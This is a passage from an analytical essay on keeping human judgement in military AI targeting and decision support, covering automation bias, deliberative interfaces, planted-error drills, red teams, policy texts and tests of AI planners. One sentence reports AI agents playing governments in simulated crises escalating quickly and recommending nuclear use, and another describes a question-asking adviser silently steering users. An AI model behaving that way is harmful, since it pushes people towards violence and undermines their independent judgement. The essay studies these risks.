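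The June 2026 conference version adds overrides at several levels, a log of dissent, audit trails and measures such as how often people override the machine. It is still an untested framework. The override rate is hard to interpret, because an officer with an excellent target list should override almost nothing. A dissent log helps only if it reaches the people who draw up the targets, and the Minab analyst's note did not reach them.

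The case for audit trails is stronger. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that a record of the information considered and the options rejected helps investigators hold a commander accountable. But such a record proves only that a photograph was on the screen, not that anyone thought about it.

IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, announced a programme called REASON in January 2023 to build something similar for analysts. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) says the programme was prompted by failures like the "Curveball" case, in which an informant invented Iraqi mobile biological weapons facilities before the 2003 invasion and analysts discounted or ignored the contrary evidence. The software would check a draft report much as a grammar checker does, pointing out weak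 reasoning and evidence the analyst had not considered, including evidence against her conclusion. Because it comments on a draft, she has usually formed a view before she gets its advice.

The programme's manager, Steven Rieber, said that busy analysts often lack time for structured methods, according to SC Magazine's *Novel AI for better intel reports under development at IARPA*. IARPA planned nearly four years of research, with an independent team to test whether reports improved, and conceded that there was "no guarantee of success". IARPA's programme page, *REASON*, lists aims and planned tests but no results. The tests assess reports that analysts write with the software, so even a good result would not show that the analysts reason better without it. Still, REASON comes closest to what was needed at Minab, because a tool that searches for contrary evidence could have found the analyst's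 2019 note, provided its search reached the separate system that held it.

Jurriaan van Diggelen and his colleagues in the Netherlands consider the whole team, rather than the screen, in designing for meaningful human control, the principle that people must make the moral decisions, with enough time, information and understanding to do so. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) sets out a three-stage method. Analysts first describe what makes a mission morally difficult, such as the presence of civilians or an enemy who uses deception. Designers then choose how to divide the work, and evaluators study the people, the machine and the setting together over a long period. People can exercise control during a battle and also beforehand, for example by banning armed ground robots in cities.

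One proposed pattern is mixed control, in which the machine does the routine work and a person takes over when she notices that a moral decision is coming. This relies on her ability to notice, which automation might weaken. Van Diggelen suggests that software could do just enough moral reasoning to flag a sensitive case and leave the decision to a person. But an officer may then assume that an unflagged case is cleared, the error that some Central Command staff allegedly made with Maven. Evaluators could check for this by changing the evidence in a file while keeping the recommendation the same, and seeing whether the officer's decision changes. Van Diggelen claims no "silver bullet" and compares the field to safety research in its early days.

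### One target, two screens

Suppose software nominates a two-storey building as a target. An approve-or-reject screen shows a satellite image with a box around the building, the label "military facility", a confidence of 91 percent, a recommended bomb and an estimate of up to two civilian deaths. The officer checks that the box is on the right building and that no field is blank, then clicks "approve". This check takes her about 30 seconds and could catch a wrong coordinate or a missing estimate.

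A deliberative screen built from all of these mechanisms might work as follows. The times are invented, but they are not generous.

| Step | What the officer does | Time | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Studies dated images without the label and records what she thinks the building is | 90 seconds | A label that doesn't fit, such as "military facility" for a building with a soccer pitch |
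| Compare hypotheses | Reads dated evidence for and against "military", "civilian" and "empty" | 2 minutes | Old evidence, or several reports that all come from one source |
| Answer a question | Names the assumption that matters most, and who last checked it | 1 minute | A belief that everyone has copied and nobody has checked |
| Answer an objection | Reads the best case against the strike and replies in a sentence | 1 minute | A reason to wait that nobody in the cell wanted to raise |
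| Weigh the options | Compares striking now, a smaller bomb, another hour and no strike | 2 minutes | Avoidable or excessive civilian harm |
| Decide | Approves, refuses or sends the file back, with a reason | 30 seconds | An approval that nobody could later explain |

The whole sequence takes eight minutes. At 300 targets a day, that is 40 hours, or five officers on eight-hour shifts. One officer using the other screen would need two and a half hours. A day with 1,000 targets would need about 17 officers. An armed force that can carry out 1,000 strikes in a day can assign 17 officers to review them, so for planned strikes on buildings, a lack of time mostly results from staffing decisions. But a mobile launcher that will drive away in four minutes would be gone before the sequence ended.

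The steps can't catch everything. If all the images are old and the database holds nothing recent, the evidence panel will show an outdated picture, neatly organised. Ghosh and colleagues' result also gives a reason to doubt that six steps are better than two. The evidence so far best supports a shorter version in which the officer examines the building without a recommendation and then names the assumption that everything depends on.

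### Friction, habit and steering

Designers call such deliberate obstacles friction, and people tend not to like it. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The less they liked and trusted a design, the better they did when the AI was wrong. However, the average difference in preference between forced and unforced designs was small enough to be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that people found forcing a nuisance than that they rejected it. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from forcing on the full task of choosing the best replacement, but they and the other participants improved about equally at spotting the right ingredient.

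*Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers working with AI, describes a participant who pasted its output word for word and rejected friction. The people who most need to slow down may be the least willing to. Ordering an officer to fill in a text box doesn't ensure that she means what she writes.

More effort doesn't guarantee more thought, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. People without protection went along with its steering 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for those who got a brief warning at the right moment. When people had to reply to the warning in writing, it had no detectable benefit. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed smaller effects. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) also found,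 in three experiments on medical decisions, that warnings reduced how far people picked up an AI's biases.

These studies were short, and habits take longer to form. *Designing for the Moment* (2026) hints at what might happen over time. Its participants got one-minute prompts about matters like exercise and eating, with a reminder two hours later, and most ignored the reminders and never went back. An officer on her two-hundredth target will have a stock sentence for each box. An armed force could at least detect this by checking whether her reasons still differ from one building to the next.

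An adviser that only asks questions can still steer an officer. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) points out that such an agent silently decides which aspect of a problem to raise next. If it asked three questions about the risks of delay and none about who lives next to the target, it would push her towards approval without recommending anything. The paper proposes that the agent state the pattern it has noticed in her thinking, ask her what the pattern means and let her choose where to go next. That would reveal the steering to her, but not to people outside the targeting cell who have an interest in it. For targeting, a fixed list of questions reviewed by lawyers would be cruder but easier to inspect.

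Deliberation also depends on how commanders use the time that software saves. According to sources quoted by +972, AI raised the number of targets that one Israeli division could generate from 50 a year to 100 a day, and staff felt that their superiors judged them by output. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call the result an induced scarcity of time, since nothing about the targets required the hurry. They add that an officer who wrongly overrides the machine will take the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the AI. If the sources are right, no interface would have fixed this. An officer with a quota will click through six steps as fast as she can, so the design would have to limit how many targets she gets. At eight minutes each, the limit would be 60 in an eight-hour shift.

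### Does a faster warning buy time to think?

An enemy's nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and the leader who may order a response has only part of that time to decide. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that it will recognise a launch in the sensor data sooner and leave people more time.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that a system can make people deliberate instead of merely approve. A high accuracy score in tests doesn't establish whether a particular alarm is real. Machine learning also makes mistakes that a human eye would not, and its reasoning is often opaque. Since a false alarm could start a nuclear war, people would have to check the output, which takes time. If software raised the alarm three minutes earlier but officers needed five more minutes to find out why, leaders would have two minutes less to decide.

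The argument shows that faster detection doesn't automatically give officers more time for judgement, but it doesn't show that they must have less. Officers already have to check alarms from existing satellites and radars. AI would leave them less time only if the extra time needed to check its alarms, compared with existing ones, exceeded the time it saved in detection. That depends on whether a second, independent sensor can confirm the launch, and on whether officers can start checking before the software has finished.

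Officers can't skip checking an alarm, because every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and partly because ground radar had not confirmed any. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov already had an idea of what an attack would look like before the system reported one, and the forcing designs try to get people to form such expectations first. An alarm three minutes earlier would have given him longer to wait for the radar, but it would not have made the satellite report more credible.

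AI may be more useful before any missile is launched. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue for its potential benefits in nuclear crises in a brief for ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025). A crisis can last for days, which gives staff time to ask for evidence that an adversary's troop movements are an exercise and evidence that they are not.

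## What training, staffing and rules keep people able to judge?

A head of government deciding whether to go to war will probably never open a decision-support system. Officials brief her, drawing on analysts who use the software. By the time it reaches her, a machine's estimate can sound like the settled view of an intelligence service. Researchers have studied AI training for journalists, doctors, librarians and construction workers, but they have paid little attention to training for these analysts and leaders.

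### Teaching leaders to doubt an estimate

Supporters of upskilling these people want to combine education in how AI works and fails, a duty to challenge what it recommends, and institutions that protect and listen to people who do. They don't expect any of these to work alone. Understanding the software changes nothing if an official keeps quiet, and officials who speak up will soon stop if their minister dislikes bad news.

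Leaders would first learn what accuracy figures mean. If software flags 100 sites as missile stores and 80 of them are, its precision is 80 percent. But if the enemy has 160 stores, the software has found only half of them, so its recall is 50 percent. A minister who hears only the precision figure may believe that a surprise attack would destroy most of the missiles. Leaders would also learn that a system trained on past crises may overlook an unusual one, and that data on where an enemy's tanks are may reveal little about what its government intends.

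Few ministers will sit through a course on this, so supporters suggest games and stories. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as American and Chinese leaders and decide how to use AI. Its designers could adapt it to a decision on war in which the machine's advice is wrong. Britain's defence laboratory has commissioned fiction for the same purpose, including a story in which over-eager commanders experimenting with AI break the rules of warfare. In a 2024 study requested by British intelligence bodies, the Alan Turing Institute recommended short expert briefings just before any high-stakes meeting that relies on AI-derived intelligence, but these would be optional, so the ministers who most need them could skip them.

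The British Ministry of Defence offers a model for the duty to challenge. In 2018, after an official inquiry criticised the groupthink that preceded the invasion of Iraq, it published *The Good Operation*, a handbook that tells staff that anyone may challenge a plan and explains how to do it reasonably. Analysts could challenge software's output in the same way, treating it as they would a colleague's draft. Some researchers would like the software itself to argue a little with its users. But people tend to trust a machine more when it seems like a person, so software that argues might persuade them even when it is wrong.

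A more ambitious idea is to have software spell out a government's unstated theory of how it will win a war and compare that theory with the actual balance of forces. This could restrain leaders who expect an easy victory. However, AI agents playing governments in simulated crises have escalated quickly and sometimes recommended using nuclear weapons, which is a reason to doubt that AI would encourage restraint.

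Institutions could also record who handled each piece of intelligence and let analysts demand an explanation before accepting an output. Allies' doubts could help too. A partner government that distrusts the software may hesitate to join an operation, which complicates planning but gives people time to ask where an estimate came from.

Supporters of this programme raise doubts about it. Trained analysts may become complacent, or too confident in their ability to spot errors. Courses go out of date, and managers may not release busy staff for refreshers. People also reasoned badly about war long before AI, and training them to question a machine won't stop them from believing what they want to believe.

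Some evidence supports the worry about overconfidence. Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), four American officers who want the armed forces to adopt AI faster, argue in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* that training determines whether people gain from AI or are misled by it. Their figures match those of a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, which is evidence against their claim. The researchers chose a business problem because the AI would get it wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with about 70 percent of those with AI and about 60 percent of those who had also received a short training in using it. The firm's researchers suspected that the training had made people overconfident.

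That training was a brief lesson in writing prompts, and a longer course on how AI fails might work better. But senior people get short courses. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who knew a little about AI over-relied on it most, and a half-day briefing would leave a minister with about that much knowledge.

Judging well also takes more than knowing how AI fails. An official can understand precision and recall and still have no idea whether a neighbour's mobilisation is a bluff, because she learns to judge that by studying neighbours and mobilisations.

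### A brigade and a staff college

One American brigade tried to automate the paperwork of planning while leaving the judgement to people. Three captains from the 101st Airborne Division described the brigade's training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, for West Point's Modern War Institute. Once, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Thirty minutes later, another tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours. It still left two-thirds of the planning time to its battalions, which the Army expects but many brigades fail to do.

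The staff also used AI to pull tasks and deadlines from the division's order, draft the mission analysis and keep timelines consistent when the plan changed. The executive officer had it write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through half an hour early. The captains call this the most underappreciated use. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out courses of action by hand at the map, without AI, and only people set the commander's intent, accepted risks and authorised fire.

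The tools wrote fluently but got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented control measures and misjudged travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline. However, the list of errors cannot include any that nobody caught. The captains also report no comparison with a staff that worked without AI and no record of how the brigade spent the hours it saved, so their claim that the time went into better thinking is an informed impression.

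Those section chiefs presumably learned to plan by writing orders themselves. Writing orders is tedious, but it is how a planner discovers that two units are due on the same bridge at the same time. Lieutenants who only correct drafts will miss that practice.

The US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, which prepares majors for senior staff posts, tries to deal with this by teaching doctrine and the planning process before AI. According to *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by two of the college's instructors, students need a sound foundation in both before AI can usefully speed them up, because otherwise they can't tell when a tool has drifted or made something up. Students then build their own tools for tasks like wargaming, medical support and mapping an enemy's vulnerabilities.

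In practice the two stages overlap. Instructors introduce AI early in the academic year, and students progress from rarely using it to using it every day. The college also plans to let students try AI for developing courses of action, the step the brigade reserved for people. A student who builds a tool and looks for its mistakes probably learns more than one who only receives its answers. But the instructors report no test of whether graduates can still plan without AI, and they stress speed more than any other benefit.

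### Scheduled work without AI

The brigade's captains tell other staffs to rehearse planning with the tools switched off, because an enemy will try to cut the connection. Other professions maintain older skills for similar reasons. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often.

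In targeting, people need the skill even when the connection works, because they are supposed to notice when the software is wrong. That changes what they should practise. The airline pilots tested in 2014 had more trouble with navigation than with steering. An analyst likewise needs practice in deciding what an unlabelled building is from conflicting evidence, and little practice in filling out a target file by hand.

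An armed force could set aside one shift in 20 for unaided practice. Officers would review files with the labels and recommendations removed, write down their judgements, and then see the machine's answer and, if known, the correct one. A cell of 17 reviewers would need one more person to cover the 5 percent of time this takes. Newcomers need far more unaided work because they are still building the skill. A sensible rule would keep them off the software until they reach a set standard without it.

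These shifts would also work as a test if the force scores people before the software arrives, uses equally difficult files each year and compares users with colleagues who don't have the system. Proportionality judgements can't be scored against an answer key, so two officers could judge the same file separately and then argue out their differences in front of a senior lawyer. Over the years, raters could see whether officers had stopped asking about people living nearby.

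### Planted errors

Airport security checks whether screeners are still paying attention by using software to insert images of guns or bombs into X-ray scans of real bags. Screeners learn immediately that an image was a test, whether they spot it or miss it, and supervisors see how often each screener succeeds. The inserted images also make threats appear more often, which helps because people overlook rare things. In a laboratory study published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people missed about 7 percent of the objects they were searching for when the objects appeared in half of the images, and about 30 percent when they appeared in one image in 100.

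In a targeting exercise, the planted error might be an old photograph with a recent date, a label copied from an outdated database, or a clinic missing from the no-strike list. In some files the software should raise no alert, because an officer who practises only on bad advice will not learn to question the absence of an alert. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the Patriot crews, thought they had needed this sort of ambiguity in their training.

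Suppose an officer reviews 60 files a day, and 2 percent of them contain errors planted for the exercise. Over 21 working days she would see about 25 planted errors. If she caught 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent, so a month of data can reveal a serious problem but is not enough to rank colleagues. Supervisors also have to count the good files she rejects, because an officer who rejected every file would catch every planted error.

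Officers will also learn what planted errors look like. A cell that gets good at finding wrong dates may get no better at noticing a soccer pitch, so whoever designs the errors has to keep inventing new kinds, preferably from real investigations, and the Minab file would be a good place to start.

### People whose job is to object

A red team is a group that an organisation asks to attack its plans or assumptions. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, pioneered the practice in the Cold War by simulating how the Soviet side would fight. Britain's Ministry of Defence publishes a red-teaming handbook, and in 2022 it set up an office for net assessment and challenge that uses wargames and outside experts.

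Decision-makers ignore a team that sits too far from them, and a team that sits too close comes to share their assumptions. The team also depends on its patron's support. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment questioned official estimates for decades but lost that support in March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with his priorities.

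A challenge can make an estimate worse, and people who want a particular answer can call themselves a red team. In 1976 Team B, a group of outside experts, disputed the CIA's assessment of Soviet military power and exaggerated several Soviet capabilities. The CIA revised its estimates, and people often cite Team B as a model of competitive analysis. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office produced alternative intelligence on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. Its head defended the work as healthy criticism of the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support a policy.

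For target lists, an armed force could reduce this danger by having a small team outside the cell draw ten of the 300 targets at random each day and investigate each from scratch, without seeing the label. If 2 percent of the list were wrong, a day's ten files would contain a mistake only about one day in five, but a week's 70 files would contain at least one about three weeks in four. After a few months the team could estimate how often the list is wrong, and officers could base their trust on that estimate instead of the manufacturer's figure.

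### What the official texts require

None of the main official texts requires anyone to measure whether people can still judge without the machine.

| Text | What it requires or recommends for people | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, 2023 version | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment; the services certify that operators have been trained on the system | A definition of "appropriate"; any test of judgement without the system |
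| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Training so that users and approvers understand a system's limits and are less prone to automation bias | Any way to check that the training works |
| UN expert group's draft text on autonomous weapons | Human judgement and control suited to the context | Software that only recommends targets; upkeep of skill |
| Japan's Basic Policy on AI, 2024 | People stay involved, because AI's role is to assist human judgement | How to keep that judgement in good order |

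The Pentagon has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012 but has never defined it clearly. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive that contains the phrase, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and prohibits no particular weapon. A Defense Department official said in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. However, the 2023 text allows autonomous weapons, subject to senior review, and does not require a human operator in the loop.

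The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could curtail commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum to teach staff to use the systems according to guidance and to know the systems' limitations, but it did not mention keeping up the ability to work without them.

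The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more specific in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require systems to keep records of how they select targets and to let operators supervise them, stop them and switch to manual control. These are all features of the machine, and a manual override does little good if the operator doesn't know when to use it. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could be more useful if it recorded what the operator noticed as well as what the system did. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

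The Political Declaration, an American initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, is not binding. It is the only one of the four that calls for training against automation bias, and because it covers military AI in general, that clause applies to decision support as well as weapons. The UN group that meets in Geneva under the treaty on certain conventional weapons included training and instructions for operators in its 2023 report, but only for autonomous weapons. Japan's policy covers commanders' decision support directly. Japan's air force and navy also stress education in AI, but the policy does not specify what officers must still be able to do without AI.

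### Staff, software and speed

The Pentagon is short of people to carry out its rules on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts. The department had left 29 of 64 planned steps incomplete, and its responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that, when asked about ten AI projects, officials for three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring them after deployment. If nobody monitors the software, it is even less likely that anyone will monitor its users.

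It is harder to show that AI caused staff cuts elsewhere. The Pentagon cut about 10 percent of its civilian staff in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on readiness (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*), but that doesn't mean software replaced them. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Congressional Research Service expects local adjustments more than force-wide reductions, partly because people have to monitor the algorithms. Still, a cell of 20 that matches one of 2,000 gives commanders a reason to cut staff, and a commander who does so will have nobody free to work a shift without AI or spend an afternoon looking for planted errors.

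Training also lags behind the software. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months. When Maven changed after Minab, an analyst who had spent a year learning where the old version failed could no longer rely on that knowledge. Annual refreshers won't fix this. Testing users with planted errors after each major update would quickly show whether they had adjusted, and it takes less time than a course.

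The strongest objection is speed. In a January speech reported by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, approved in April without announcement, describes future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, and says the pace of war and adversaries' progress may require full autonomy, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. It calls for ethical guidelines but leaves them to be written later.

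An opponent's speed is a good reason to automate some defences and can shorten a review in wartime, but it is a poor reason to skip practice without AI in peacetime, when a day of practice delays no strike and gives the enemy no advantage. Once a war starts, an armed force must rely on the people it has already trained to judge. No commander was going to send analysts away to practise on the first day against Iran, for example. The brigade at Fort Polk also got faster without handing over any decision about the fight, by automating its typing and formatting.

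## Would replacing human judgement do less harm?

Keeping people able to judge takes training, spare staff and time working without the software, which is justified only if they judge well enough. Human judgement has a poor record in war. The crew of the *Vincennes* reported that a climbing airliner was descending towards them, and about one in ten American troops surveyed in Iraq in 2006 admitted mistreating civilians. If machines would kill fewer of the wrong people, an armed force that insists on human judgement accepts extra deaths.

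### Machines that do not want revenge

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he didn't expect them to behave perfectly. Defenders of autonomous weapons still cite his argument.

One of Arkin's main reasons for thinking robots could do less harm is that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier at a checkpoint who can't tell whether a driver is reaching for a gun may shoot first, because waiting could kill him. A commander can send a robot closer or let it risk being shot before it fires. A robot also feels no fear, and no rage after a friend's death. It could carry sensors that see through walls, and combine reports from more sources than a person could read in the same time. Arkin hopes that a robot serving alongside soldiers would report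 their abuses, and that the soldiers would behave better in its presence.

He also points to scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new facts into the story they already believe. This may partly explain why the crew of the *Vincennes* misread a display that contradicted what they believed. A robot need not have this weakness, though one trained mostly on attacks might develop something like it.

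Arkin relies heavily on the 2006 survey, in which 17 percent of the troops agreed that they should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. In the same survey, 45 percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. He concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield, even after training. That seems too pessimistic. Soldiers in one brigade in Iraq reported less needless damage to property after ethics training in 2007–08, though the study had no control group.

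Several of his reasons also apply only to people in physical danger, and an officer at a targeting desk is usually safe. She may still be tired, hurried or angry, and a machine would be none of these. But somebody has to decide how many civilian deaths to allow for each kind of target, and an angry government can set that number high. The machine would then apply it thousands of times, without the reluctance that kept Paul Scharre's sniper team from considering shooting a child.

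Arkin acknowledged in 2010 that nobody yet knew how to turn treaties into rules a machine could reason with in real time, how to make it reliably tell fighters from civilians, or how to make clear who would answer for its mistakes. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

### Is it wrong not to use them?

In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023), the Dutch researchers Meerveld and colleagues argued that the debate had concentrated on weapons that fire by themselves and neglected the rest of military decision-making, where AI could make up for human weaknesses. In their view, an ethical assessment has to count better performance as well as new risks. The law of war gives their argument some support, because it requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. If a tool would find the soccer pitch that analysts missed,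 it is hard to defend a commander who has the tool and doesn't use it.

Meerveld and colleagues, however, were recommending decision support. Their argument shows that refusing to use a good machine can be wrong, but it does not show that armed forces should remove the person from the decision. To justify that, one would also have to show that the person makes the result worse or suffers for no good reason.

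The philosopher Erich Riesen argues for the second of these possibilities in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the Blog of the APA. He starts from a principle that the philosopher Bradley Strawser used in 2010 to defend drones: a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends the principle to moral and psychological risk. Soldiers who kill may live with guilt, depression and post-traumatic stress, and some suffer moral injury. If an autonomous weapon keeps to the laws of war as well as the average weapon under human control, he thinks a state has strong reasons to use it, because doing so would spare its own soldiers this harm without causing more harm to civilians. Unlike Arkin's argument, Riesen's doesn't require the weapon to be better than people.

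To show that spreading moral burdens matters, Riesen imagines a strike on a house that holds three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven officers, ethicists and civilians votes in secret. Assuming both would choose equally well, Riesen prefers the panel. He thinks blame, like pain, does disproportionately more harm as it increases, so it is better for eleven people to carry a share each than for one person to carry it all. Autonomous weapons would spread the blame for a mistake to designers, testers, companies and the officials who set the rules, where he thinks much of it belongs. He concludes only that states should not ban such weapons now and should keep developing them.

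### Tests of machines against planners

Evidence that machines can outperform trained staff comes mainly from the US Air Force. In 2025 it ran three short experiments, called DASH, in which software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. A fourth comparison comes from the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth. "Error" did not mean the same thing in all four.

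| Test | Task | Time | What the score meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Planning | AI about seven times faster | Mistakes, not further specified | AI made no more than people |
| DASH 2 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Whether a plan would work | About level with people, with subtle flaws |
| DASH 3 | Whole courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Share of plans that were "viable and tactically valid" | Best tool 97%, people 48% |
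| Staff college | Analysing a mission | 2 hours for two students with AI, about 5 for fourteen without | Likeness to the fourteen students' work | 60%, or 90% without the slides that relied on graphics |

Accounts of the second experiment differ. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official report by Deb Henley, described the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the plans were not completely viable, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the example of choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be true if people made as many mistakes. Subtle errors also take an expert to catch. Henley reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent,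 which suggests that such scores are far from settled after two weeks of programming.

By the third experiment, the machines were outperforming human planners. Teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange signal and protect a drifting warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that fewer than half of the plans people made would have worked. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave reasons to be cautious about the result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their training and put them under stress. One participant, an airman with two years' experience, knew nothing about electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages of documents beforehand,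 and people forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it.

The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for typical human performance. A fairer comparison would pair the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Stress, unfamiliar problems and too much reading are ordinary conditions in war, so including them makes a test more realistic. The tools were also hasty prototypes, and software will have improved since. But drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force counts in making an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for use.

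The case for replacement depends most on how well the battle managers could judge the best tool's plans, which the published results don't show. Someone who writes bad plans in a hurry may still be good at spotting the flaw in a machine's plan. Keeping the battle managers would have helped if they had caught most of the tool's bad plans and passed the good ones, but not if they had replaced good plans with their own. The results also don't include a score for civilian harm, so "viable" means that a plan would have achieved its purpose.

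In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools into one chain. One captain said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared before the analysis was finished. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's announcement of a later sprint, had no accuracy figures either, but Ohlund said future experiments would use ambiguous problems in which "there is no perfect answer".

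Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes the staff college's test. Two students built AI agents on a Palantir platform and produced a full mission briefing, while fourteen classmates did the same work by the usual method. The pair spent 4 person-hours and the classmates about 70. The scoring counted an exact match with the classmates' briefing as 100 percent, so a better briefing would have lost marks for being different. The AI gained nothing from its mission statements, although the instructor and student who wrote the article judged them clearer than the people's. The AI also had real shortcomings. It could describe a map but not draw one, and it left out risk assessments because its instructions had not asked for them. With one pair, one staff and one scenario, the test shows that two people can now do most of a large staff's writing, but not whose plan would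 have worked better in battle.

### When a person makes the machine worse

Suppose that a machine and an officer separately judge whether a site is military or civilian, and the officer then makes the final decision. The machine is right 95 percent of the time and the officer 85 percent, and their errors are independent, meaning that the officer is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is. If they agree, that answer stands. The officer can affect the result only when they disagree, and exactly one of them is then right.

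Write m for the machine's accuracy and h for the officer's. The machine alone is right in m(1−h) of all cases, and the officer alone in h(1−m). The machine's share of the disagreements is therefore

m(1−h) / [m(1−h) + h(1−m)]

With these figures, the threshold is 0.1425 / 0.185, or 77 percent. An officer who settles fewer than 77 percent of the disagreements correctly makes the pair less accurate than the machine alone. If her own accuracy falls to 75 percent, the threshold rises to 86 percent. Losing skill therefore makes her right less often and also raises the share of disagreements she must settle correctly to improve on the machine.

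| Out of 2,000 sites | Officer 85%, independent errors | Officer 75%, independent errors | Officer 85%, shared errors (correlation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,615 | 1,425 | 1,662 |
| Only the machine right | 285 | 475 | 238 |
| Only the officer right | 85 | 75 | 38 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 25 | 62 |
| Disagreements she must settle correctly | 77% | 86% | 86% |

The threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. An officer who always defers to the machine is right in 77 percent of the disagreements, and she improves on that if more than half of her overrides are right. If she overrides the machine in 60 of the 370 disagreements and is right in 40 of them, she saves a net 20 sites and raises the pair's accuracy to 96 percent. But overrides chosen at random would be right only 23 percent of the time, so she has to know which cases are suspicious.

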